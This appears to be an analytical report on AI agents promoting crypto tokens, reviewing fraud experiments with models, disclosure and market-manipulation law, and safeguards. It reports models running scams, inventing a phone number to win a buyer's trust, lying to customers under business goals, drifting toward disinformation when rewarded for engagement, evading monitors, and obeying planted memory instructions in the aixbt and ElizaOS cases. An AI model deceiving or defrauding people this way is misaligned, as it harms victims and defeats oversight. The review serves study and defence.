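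In the cases so far, agents have mostly used payment to support persuasion. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes one of RentAHuman's first tasks, in which an agent called Symbient offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The sign would be poor value as street advertising for a token. If one passer-by in a thousand spent $20, 5,000 people would have to see it to bring in $100 of purchases, and the agent would keep only part of that. But a photograph of the sign could reach far more people online at no extra cost. Lobstar Wilde's errands likewise gave it stories to post.

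A worker's proof that a task is finished can also serve as promotion. YeckehZaare points out that the worker may have to provide it by posting publicly or using a personal account. The message then comes from a real person, whose friends may trust it more than a post from the agent.

An agent that pays people still has to persuade them that the money will arrive and that the task is worth the trouble. Adi's $110 offer and ten messages did not persuade Rogers, although a reporter testing the site may be harder to recruit than someone who needs the money. Lobstar Wilde, which already had an audience, offered $500, and a man climbed a mountain to earn it.

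## Whether agents deceive when money or attention is the goal

An agent with money and followers could raise funds honestly, so the risk argument depends on its fifth premise, that agents will deceive people when someone tells them to or when deception brings a reward. An operator who orders a fraud needs a model that obeys, but asking only for more income may also lead to deception if false posts earn more than true ones.

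### A simulated fraud ring

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of agents told to defraud people. It simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters' instructions openly described a financial scam and told them to get as many people as possible to transfer money. Their opening posts came from a collection covering 28 kinds of fraud, from fake lotteries to romance scams. A typical fraud began with a public post, moved to private messages in which the fraudster built trust, and ended with a request for payment.

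The researchers measured success in two ways. The conversation rate is the share of private conversations between fraudsters and ordinary users that ended in a successful fraud. The population rate is the share of all ordinary users who had fallen for a fraud by the end.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
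| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

The two rates differ because the conversation rate doesn't measure how many people the fraudsters approach. A ring that talks to five people and cheats four of them has a conversation rate of 80%, but in a population of 100 its population rate is 4%. DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters privately contacted about 75% of the ordinary users, while DeepSeek-V3's contacted 16%. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with GPT-4o's 193, and this activity kept its posts prominent in a feed that favoured recent material. Activity alone wasn't enough to defraud many users, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users.

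When the researchers stopped fraudster agents running on DeepSeek-R1 from privately sharing information and planning together, the conversation rate fell from 60.2% to 35.0% and the population rate from 41% to 17%. In one case of such planning, a lead agent told its accomplices to pose as relatives or officials. The drop in both rates supports part of the warning about swarms, although these agents started with a shared instruction and could recognise one another's posts.

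Success also increased with conversation length. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of conversations within 5 rounds and 60.2% within 40. Ren and colleagues suspect that long conversations weaken the victim's ability to recognise fraud. But longer conversations also give the victim more opportunities to pay, so the increase doesn't prove that trust grew.

The models rarely refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action, but among the other models the highest refusal rate was only 0.3%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

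The study's main weakness is that its victims were language models. Fraudsters played by DeepSeek-V3 cheated 11% of the ordinary users when Qwen-2.5-32B played those users, but only 1% when DeepSeek-V3 played them too, and in that second setup no private conversation succeeded. The rates therefore depend heavily on which model plays the victim, and nobody knows which model, if any, is about as gullible as a person.

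Fraudsters also made up a large share of accounts, one in eleven. When the researchers kept ten fraudsters and raised the number of ordinary users from 100 to 200 and then 500, the share of ordinary users who were defrauded fell from 12% to 7.5% and then 1.4%. The number of victims went from 12 to 15 and then 7. A lower rate on a larger platform therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims per fraudster.

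### Warnings, bans and shared information

Ren and colleagues tried three countermeasures, with these results against DeepSeek-V3:

| Countermeasure | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 15% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 50.0% | 10% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 6.7% | 3% |
| All ordinary users encouraged to share warnings | 12.5% | 2% |

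The population rate without countermeasures is 15% here and 11% in the main results, so differences of a few points may mean little. The researchers interpret the higher conversation rate under warning labels as a sign that the fraudsters adapted, but the evidence for this is thin. Their record of who contacted whom implies about 24 private conversations, so the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% could be a single extra success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conversation rate fell under the same warnings.

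The monitor was a language model that read each account's public activity and gave it a risk score. It caught about three-quarters of DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. In another test, the remaining fraudsters could learn from each ban, and the share the monitor caught fell from about 90% to 75%. One fraudster it missed posted mostly about art and charity, with an occasional urgent request for money. An entertaining agent with a token could be similarly hard to classify, because most of its posts would be harmless jokes.

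Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half the ordinary users took part. But those users were told to warn others and had no stake in the fraud. A token holder who discovers that the token's promoter is lying has a financial reason to sell before telling anyone.

### Newer models asked to run a scam

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current models on a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers free patio furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations with buyers of varying caution, and the same model also played the buyer. In 61% of all the conversations, the buyer paid in advance. The results for seven of the models were:

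| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused, but it usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. A count of refusals would therefore miss much of what protected buyers. Kimi K3, by contrast, invented a phone number in 16 conversations when the most guarded buyer wanted proof of dealing with a real person, and the buyer paid in all 16.

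In 133 conversations, the seller recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway. But the instructions never mentioned a scam or said that the furniture wouldn't arrive. A model could reasonably have thought it was playing an honest person who charges for delivery, so the number of payments overstates how often models knowingly agreed to defraud someone. Inventing a phone number is deceptive either way. A real scammer could also give a model the same innocent-sounding instructions, so their ambiguity does little to reduce the risk to buyers.

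The two experiments are too different to show whether refusals have become more common. Current models vary a great deal in how often they refuse, so one that always refuses offers little protection if an operator can choose another that complies. Squire found that running the seller's side of the conversation cost less than half a cent per payment with the four cheapest models.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a more reassuring study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models gave human fraudsters little useful information beyond what the web offers, unless the fraudsters worked hard to get around safeguards. This is compatible with Squire's result, because a scammer who already knows what to say still needs someone to hold the conversations, and a model can do that.

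We therefore have good evidence for the first half of the premise as a claim about obedience. We don't know how many real people such agents would cheat.

### Training a model to win an audience

An operator may reward deception without ever asking for it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. Another model, playing 20 people with different biographies, read two versions of each text and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In one variant, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought.

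The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two comparisons combine results from different training runs. The table below uses the text-feedback runs and matches each gain with the change in deception or disinformation in the same model. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version.

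| Task and model | Gain (points) | Texts with false content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, but it remained rare. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so Llama's increase in the sales task amounts to about three more misleading pitches. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49, is much more convincing. Llama became more popular on social media while its posts became more accurate, so deception was not the only way to gain popularity.

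The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no biography. On average, misleading sales claims again became more common, by 18%, but disinformation in the election task did not change.

In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, human participants chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. This is evidence that training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. The participants also never received the products, whereas real customers can discover that a "silicone" watch case is made of something else and warn others.

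### Feedback without retraining

Most operators don't retrain a model on their sales figures, but a model can also adjust its posts by reading how earlier ones performed. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Pan and colleagues tested a GPT-4 Twitter agent that tried to increase engagement, and its tweets became more toxic. Wan and colleagues repeated the test on four models from 2025 or earlier. Toxicity tended to rise over successive revisions in 76% of GPT-4's runs and 85% of Llama 3.1 405B's, but in only 55% of GPT-3.5's.

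Toxic posts are not necessarily deceptive, and a model supplied the engagement scores, but the experiment matters here because the change required only a record of past results. Wan and colleagues also found a partial remedy, in which GPT-4 first listed safety rules for the task and then chose among several rewritten drafts. Toxicity still rose in 37% of runs.

The closest experiment to an agent with a token is a simulated stock market in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025). Byrd built a trading program that learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio. It chose how much to buy or sell and, separately, how positive or negative its social media posts should be. A small language model wrote the posts, and a second trader bought or sold according to the sentiment of the posts in its feed.

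Nobody told the program to mislead the other trader, and it had no information about what its choices meant. Yet its average daily profit was about $803 when its posts reached the other trader, compared with $533 when it didn't post. Profits rose for seven of the nine stocks, but for most stocks they varied by more than $1,000 from trial to trial, so chance may explain part of the difference. The other trader was also easy to influence, because it followed the sentiment of the posts in its feed and never learned to discount any source.

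### An agent whose income depends on its token

Suppose an agent earns a fee whenever someone trades its token, as Lobstar Wilde did. It writes two drafts at a time, tries both on its audience, and learns from whichever produces more trading. At first, 2% of its drafts contain a false claim. If f is the share of false drafts and w the chance that a false draft beats a true one, the share after one round of learning is

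f² + 2f(1 − f)w

The first term covers pairs where both drafts are false, and the second covers pairs where only one is false and it wins. If false drafts beat true ones 60% of the time, their share grows from 2% to about 11% after ten rounds, but if they win only 40% of the time, it shrinks to about 0.2%. The same reward can therefore make an agent more or less honest, depending on how the audience responds to false claims.

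Crypto traders may not punish false claims quickly enough to deter them. The agent collects its fee when the trade happens, while a buyer may not discover the lie until much later, if ever. Participants in the debating experiments were also poor at noticing false claims. But an agent that needs the same followers for years has more to lose from being caught than one whose operator plans to abandon it next month.

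If false drafts tend to be more exciting, an operator who picks among drafts by hand, as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal, can produce the same effect without the model learning anything.

### Orders, rewards and the model's own tendencies

An agent may deceive people because its operator ordered it to, because the reward encourages it, or because the model has a tendency to deceive that it would show in other settings too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these causes better than most. Eighteen models played customer-service agents serving people entitled to something, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. Some agents then received only a business goal that favoured denying the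 claim, while others received an explicit order to deny it and give a false explanation.

On average, the models lied in about 25% of conversations with the business goal alone and about 69% with the order. The averages conceal large differences. With customers who began with little trust in the agent, the results for four models were:

| Model | Lied with a business goal only | Lied when told to |
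|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lied mostly when ordered to, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied without being told to. Because models differ in this way, DeepMind's comparison of a hidden goal with an instruction to manipulate, which tested only one model, can't predict how every model will behave.

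The researchers also trained a few open models with rewards that favoured the company, and found no significant increase in lying. That counts against a general rule that commercial rewards make models dishonest. The training was small in scale, though, and El and Zou rewarded different behaviour.

A model's tendency to deceive is hard to judge from its behaviour in neutral conditions. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of nearly identical professional tasks, one neutral and one with added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting demands. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived far less often than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral versions (3% against 58%) but more often in the altered ones (almost 100% against 83%). Some of the added demands came close to instructions to deceive, such as a requirement to preserve a conclusion that new evidence contradicted.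 The figures also combine all four kinds of change, so they don't isolate the effect of a reward.

In a live account, different evidence would point to each cause:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Operator's orders | The instructions call for deception, or the deception starts when they change |
| Reward | Deception grows as the agent learns which posts earn money, and shrinks when its income no longer depends on them |
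| Model's tendencies | Deception continues under neutral instructions without a reward, and changes when the operator installs another model |

An operator could test the effect of the reward by hiding sales figures from the agent in randomly chosen weeks and counting its false claims every week. The operator could test the effect of the model's own tendencies by replacing the model and keeping everything else the same. The two causes can also combine, as when a reward affects only models already inclined to exaggerate.

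A test of whether agents deceive first has to rule out honest mistakes. If an agent falsely posts that it owns none of a token, researchers could check the software's logs to see whether the prompt included its wallet balance. If it did, ignorance is unlikely to explain the false post, though the model may have misread the balance.

Outsiders have much less evidence. They can compare an agent's claims about tokens in its wallet with its claims about other tokens. If the false claims mostly favour its own holdings, general carelessness is an unlikely explanation, but the pattern could come from an order, a reward or a person choosing the posts. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, its rejected drafts and the results it had seen, which normally only the operator has.

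## Disclosure rules, market law and liability

The risk argument's sixth premise is that present safeguards do not prevent agents from manipulating people for money. Many legal safeguards require the people behind a post to disclose facts, such as that software wrote it or that they own what it praises. This avoids the difficult question of why an agent posted something.

To test these rules, suppose an agent on X holds 500,000 units of a memecoin called FROG. It posts that FROG is the funniest coin of the year, chats with anyone who replies, and sells its holding once followers have pushed up the price. It never mentions that it is software or that it owns FROG. In the earlier pool example, posting before a sale of this size earned the agent an extra $66,667, all of it from followers.

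### Disclosing that the account is software

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a 2018 law, forbids using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the intent is also to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to get them to buy or sell goods or services, or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

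The FROG posts may not meet all these conditions. They express an opinion and contain no false statement, so it would be hard to show that the operator meant to deceive anyone about their content. It is also unclear whether a memecoin counts as "goods or services". The law defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the posts are not the result of a person. An operator who picks each post from several drafts, as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal, could argue that the account is not a bot. The case against the operator would be much stronger if the agent claimed to be a human trader who had never owned any FROG.

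California legislators tried to update the law in 2025. According to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), their bill would have defined a bot partly by whether a reasonable person could believe it was human. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill back that August.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since August 2, 2026. These duties apply to systems at every risk level, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* notes that it left the transparency duties largely unchanged.

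Under Article 50, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This should cover the FROG agent's replies and private messages. An ordinary post may not count as direct interaction, because it is addressed to nobody in particular. Another disclosure duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Market commentary such as aixbt's might fall under that duty, but jokes about FROG probably don't.

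Providers must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* describes a four-month grace period for this duty, which would have ended on December 2, 2026. Such marks could help platforms find AI-written posts, but followers wouldn't see them.

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but not those that Article 50 covers, so using free software would not exempt the FROG agent. An operator who assembles an agent and launches it under their own name may count as its provider. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

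In 2025, X's developer policy required anyone running a bot through X's programming interface to state clearly what the account was and who was responsible for it. That rule is better for this purpose than California's because it applies whether or not the bot is selling anything, and it identifies a person. But X has to notice the bot and choose to act. The 2025 labelling rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube dealt mainly with realistic images, audio and video, so they would usually not have covered a text post about a token.

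### Whether a label makes people harder to persuade

Even if the FROG agent labelled its posts as AI-written, they might persuade people just as well. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

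The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written raised it by 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more, so even at the low end, the label would remove less than a fifth of the effect. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so people ignoring or doubting the label does not explain its lack of effect.

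Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. But such ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes people's minds, which Gallegos and colleagues measured directly.

Their result may not fully carry over to token promotion. The messages gave reasons and evidence, which readers can weigh no matter who wrote them, and participants had no money at stake. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal and human. On the Reddit forum, a label would have discredited the AI account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother. But a label might even attract buyers to an agent's token. Truth Terminal became famous because people thought an AI was writing its posts.

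A label can also be useful without making any single message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that it may help people decide what to read, or slow the spread of AI-written material. Whether it helps against false consensus depends on its wording. If one operator runs twenty accounts that all recommend FROG, putting the operator's name on each account would reveal that the recommendations have a single source, while "written by AI" would not.

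### Disclosing that the account owns the token

*Article 91* of MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto markets, covers the agent's hidden holding. Under it, people commit market manipulation if they use traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about a crypto-asset they already hold, without disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time, and then profit from the opinion's effect on the price. Mamo TCV's *MiCA prevention of market abuse*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of an analyst who buys a token, posts enthusiastically about it on a social platform and sells when the price moves. The FROG agent does the same thing, and the rule applies even though its posts contain no false statement.

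Disclosure has to be proper and effective. A plain statement in the post that the account owns FROG and may sell it would probably meet that standard, but a wallet address that followers could look up probably would not.

An agent could still fall outside this clause in several ways:

- **Where the token trades.** MiCA's market abuse rules cover tokens that a crypto trading platform has admitted, or that someone has asked one to admit. A new memecoin that trades only in a liquidity pool may therefore not be covered, although it is the kind of token that a small audience can move most easily.
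- **How the agent got its tokens.** The clause applies to someone who has "taken positions". Strangers gave Truth Terminal most of its tokens, and its lawyers could argue that receiving a gift is not taking a position.
- **How the agent earns money.** Lobstar Wilde received a fee on each trade. Such an agent can profit from activity without selling anything, and it isn't clear that this is profit from an effect on the price.

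The article's broader ban might fill some of these gaps, because it also covers behaviour that gives misleading signals about demand for a crypto-asset (Better Regulation, *Article 91 Prohibition of market manipulation*). Twenty accounts posing as independent fans of a listed token could well give such signals.

It is uncertain how courts will read these provisions. MiCA borrows much of its content from the EU's older law on market abuse in shares and bonds. But *Crypto-asset market abuse under EU MiCA*, a scholarly analysis, points out that MiCA leaves some of the borrowed terms undefined and contains no explicit instruction for courts to consult the older law. The *Guidelines on supervisory practices to prevent and detect market abuse* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, are meant to make national authorities enforce the rules consistently. The guidelines should help authorities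 detect abuse, but they can't extend the rules to tokens that MiCA doesn't cover.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI systems, whatever the product. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

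The Act's introductory text includes damage to financial interests among the relevant harms. Someone who lost their savings in FROG would have a good claim to significant harm. Most buyers would not, since typical holders of agent tokens lost a few dollars or less. If 5,000 followers share a loss of $66,667, each loses about $13. But Article 5 refers to harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals, so a regulator could argue that harm should be measured by the total loss.

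It would be harder to show that the agent used a deceptive technique, because the FROG posts conceal a fact but don't invent a deadline or lie about who else is buying. The ban would apply more clearly to an agent that did those things, although a regulator would still have to show that the deception changed what buyers did. Article 5 therefore adds the most protection against aggressive manipulation that causes large losses, while MiCA is more useful against undisclosed self-interest, provided the token is listed.

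### US law on promotion and fraud

US securities law offers little protection to buyers of memecoins. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stated that memecoins are generally not securities, because people buy them for entertainment and speculation, not for a share in a business. The statement has no legal force, and it doesn't cover a product that someone calls a memecoin merely to avoid securities law. In November 2025, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, classed tokens that refer to internet memes as "digital collectibles", which he did not regard as securities.

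Tokens tied to a working agent may be more likely to count as securities than joke tokens such as FROG. Under a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Someone who buys FROG for the joke doesn't expect anyone to work for them, but a buyer of a trading agent's token may expect its developers to improve the agent and share the profits, which is much closer to an ordinary investment.

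Whether a token is a security matters because one of the clearest US rules on paid promotion applies only to securities. Anyone paid by an issuer to publicise a security must disclose the payment. In 2022 Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a crypto token without disclosing that she was paid $250,000 to do so. The rule would not apply to FROG if FROG is not a security. Even if it is, the rule might not cover an agent that bought the token and praised it without being paid to promote it.

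Consumer law is broader, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against deceptive commercial practices. Under FTC guidance, people who endorse a product should disclose any connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect. This guidance fits an agent whose operator created FROG, or one that received free tokens from FROG's promoters. It fits less well if the agent bought its tokens on the open market and has no connection with their creator.

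Fraud law applies to any kind of asset. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money through false statements sent electronically, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can pursue fraud and manipulation in the sale of commodities, which include many crypto tokens. In 2021 federal prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against John McAfee, the antivirus pioneer. They alleged that he and his associates bought obscure coins, recommended them on Twitter while hiding their holdings, and sold when prices rose, earning about $2 million. McAfee died before trial, so no jury considered the evidence against him. The alleged scheme closely resembles the FROG example, except that a person wrote the tweets and chose when to sell.

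The FROG agent would be harder to prosecute because it makes no false statement. In US law, silence is usually fraudulent only if the speaker had a duty to reveal something or told a half-truth. A post that calls a coin funny is not obviously false or a half-truth. The case would be much easier if the agent wrote that it was "holding FROG forever" and sold an hour later, provided prosecutors could show that the plan to sell existed when it posted.

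### When nobody intended the post

The operator may have told the agent only to increase interest in FROG, and not to hide anything. Whether this is a defence depends on the rule:

| Rule | What it targets | Does the operator's intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Hiding that an account is a bot | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Failing to disclose AI | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | The operator need not intend the harm |
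| MiCA, clause on opinions | Hiding a holding and profiting from an opinion | The clause doesn't mention intent |
| FTC rules on deception | Misleading commercial claims | No |
| Federal wire fraud | Obtaining money through false statements | Yes |

Rules that don't depend on intent suit agents better, because an investigator can check the post and the wallet without working out what the operator intended. They also give operators a reason to supervise their agents. However, they can penalise someone whose agent made a mistake, such as misreading its balance and denying that it owned a token.

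Intent can also develop after an agent is deployed. If operators read complaints that the agent is hiding its holdings but leave it running and keep the profits, they will find it harder to claim that the deception was an accident.

### Operator, developer, platform and wallet provider

Since an agent has no legal identity, a person or company has to answer for its posts. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing the human choices that made an injury possible. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of such choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. Hilbert argues that a person can be responsible for a known kind of failure without having predicted the particular output.

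The operator made most of these choices for the FROG agent. The operator launched it, gave it a wallet and a goal, could have read its posts, and probably received the money. The company that trained the model made choices about the model's honesty but may never have heard of FROG.

Banks have recently taken a similar view of customers who use agents. Under terms added to its online banking agreement in November, Citi (2026) treats anything an outside agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer. This includes mistakes, actions that go beyond the customer's instructions, and actions by strangers if the login leaks. US law limits what customers can lose through unauthorised transfers, so classing these transfers as authorised could remove that protection, although the terms make an exception where the law requires a different result.

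Citi's approach is part of a wider change. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citi moved in October 2026 to keep outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, while Wells Fargo allowed them at the customer's risk. One reason is that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer.

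These terms only divide losses between a bank and its customer, so they don't determine what FROG's buyers, who never agreed to them, could recover. But they make it harder for an operator to argue that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous agent does, at least when the money passes through a bank.

Developers are easier to find than anonymous operators and have more money. Several American proposals would make it easier to sue them, though none is law:

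- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers over financial harm from AI, among other injuries. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), it would also treat a business that substantially modifies a system, or misuses it intentionally, as a developer.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October.
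- The SAFE AI Act exists as an outline from November 19, 2026. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for companies building frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

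The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would matter most if the FROG agent hid its holding without being told to. Fraud law is also weakest in that case, because no person may have intended to deceive. Supporters can argue that only developers can make a model less inclined to lie, and that models differ greatly in how often they lie. Opponents can reply that a developer cannot foresee every goal an operator might set, and that an operator who wants to avoid a cautious company's model can download a free one and retrain it.

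Platforms in the United States have strong protection under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents people from suing a website over what someone else posted on it. X can usually rely on this protection if an outside operator's agent posts about FROG, but it is less clear whether a company can when its own model wrote the text. Blackburn's draft would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. In the EU, a platform can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up, which gives victims a reason to report an agent's posts.

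A wallet provider is the hardest of the four to blame. It may sign the transaction that sells the FROG, but selling a token is legal, and the provider may not know about the posts that made the sale profitable. However, it may have the operator's email address or bank account on file, which could help identify someone whom followers know only by the agent's name.

If nobody can identify the operator, suing becomes much harder but not always impossible. In 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, a group that ran a crypto trading system through votes by its token holders. A court let the agency deliver the papers through a chat box on the group's website and a post in its online forum. When nobody defended the case, the court ordered a penalty of $643,542 and the closure of the website. The court could treat Ooki DAO as a legal person because it was an association of people. When an agent has a single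 unknown operator, there is no association to sue and there are no members to pursue.

### Whether fraud law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that someone who uses an agent to lie about a token commits the same fraud as someone who types the lie. The McAfee case shows that US authorities will pursue a promoter over tweets. New disclosure rules may mainly burden honest operators, since people willing to commit fraud will also ignore labelling rules. Specialised laws also become outdated, as California's definition of a bot has.

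The opposing argument is that fraud law doesn't clearly cover some conduct. The FROG agent told no lies, and if its operator wanted only publicity, prosecutors may have no fraud to charge. Some pending legislation would not help much. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as introduced, would ban using AI to impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud. It could apply to the invented veteran in the Patriot Bait scheme, but like fraud law it depends on intent, and the FROG agent need not impersonate anyone.

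Small losses also make enforcement harder. A buyer who lost $13 won't hire a lawyer. Buyers' combined losses may be large enough to interest a regulator, but an agency with limited staff will probably prefer a case with bigger losses and a defendant it can find.

Whether penalties deter anyone depends heavily on the chance of being caught. Suppose an operator gains G from a deceptive promotion and, if caught, must repay it and pay a fine of F. If p is the chance of being caught, the promotion is profitable on average as long as

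p < G / (G + F)

With a gain of $66,667 and a fine of the same size, the operator can expect to profit unless the chance of being caught is at least 50%. A fine nine times as large lowers that threshold to 10%. Raising fines helps less than this calculation implies, because an operator may have spent the money or hidden it where courts can't reach it.

Fraud law is probably adequate against an identifiable operator who makes false statements and takes in a large sum. The EU's rule on undisclosed holdings is an improvement for cases where the operator doesn't lie, and the United States could adopt a similar duty for memecoins without deciding whether they are securities. Neither fraud law nor a disclosure duty helps much when the operator is anonymous and each victim loses little. In those cases, a reliable way to connect an account or wallet to a responsible person would help more than another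 ban on deception.

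## Limits on wallets, checks on accounts and tests of models

Disclosure rules and fraud law mostly take effect after someone has lost money, but technical safeguards can act earlier. A wallet can block a transfer, a platform can limit how many accounts one person runs, and a developer can test a model for manipulation before releasing it. The main weakness of these safeguards is that the operator often decides whether to use them.

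### The aixbt theft and false memories

On March 18, 2025, the AI market commentator aixbt sent an attacker 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post from aixbt's account saying it "got baited" into sending the money. But The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported that the agent's maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated it and blamed a break-in to the project's dashboard.

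The AI Incident Database describes a sequence that is consistent with most of both accounts. The attacker reportedly entered the dashboard and left two fraudulent instructions, which the agent then carried out. If so, the instructions came through the operator's channel, and even a model better at spotting tricks might have obeyed them.

Attackers can also plant false instructions in an agent's stored memory. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used one chat service to plant a false entry in the memory of an ElizaOS agent. When someone later asked the agent on X to make a payment, it sent the money to the researchers' address.

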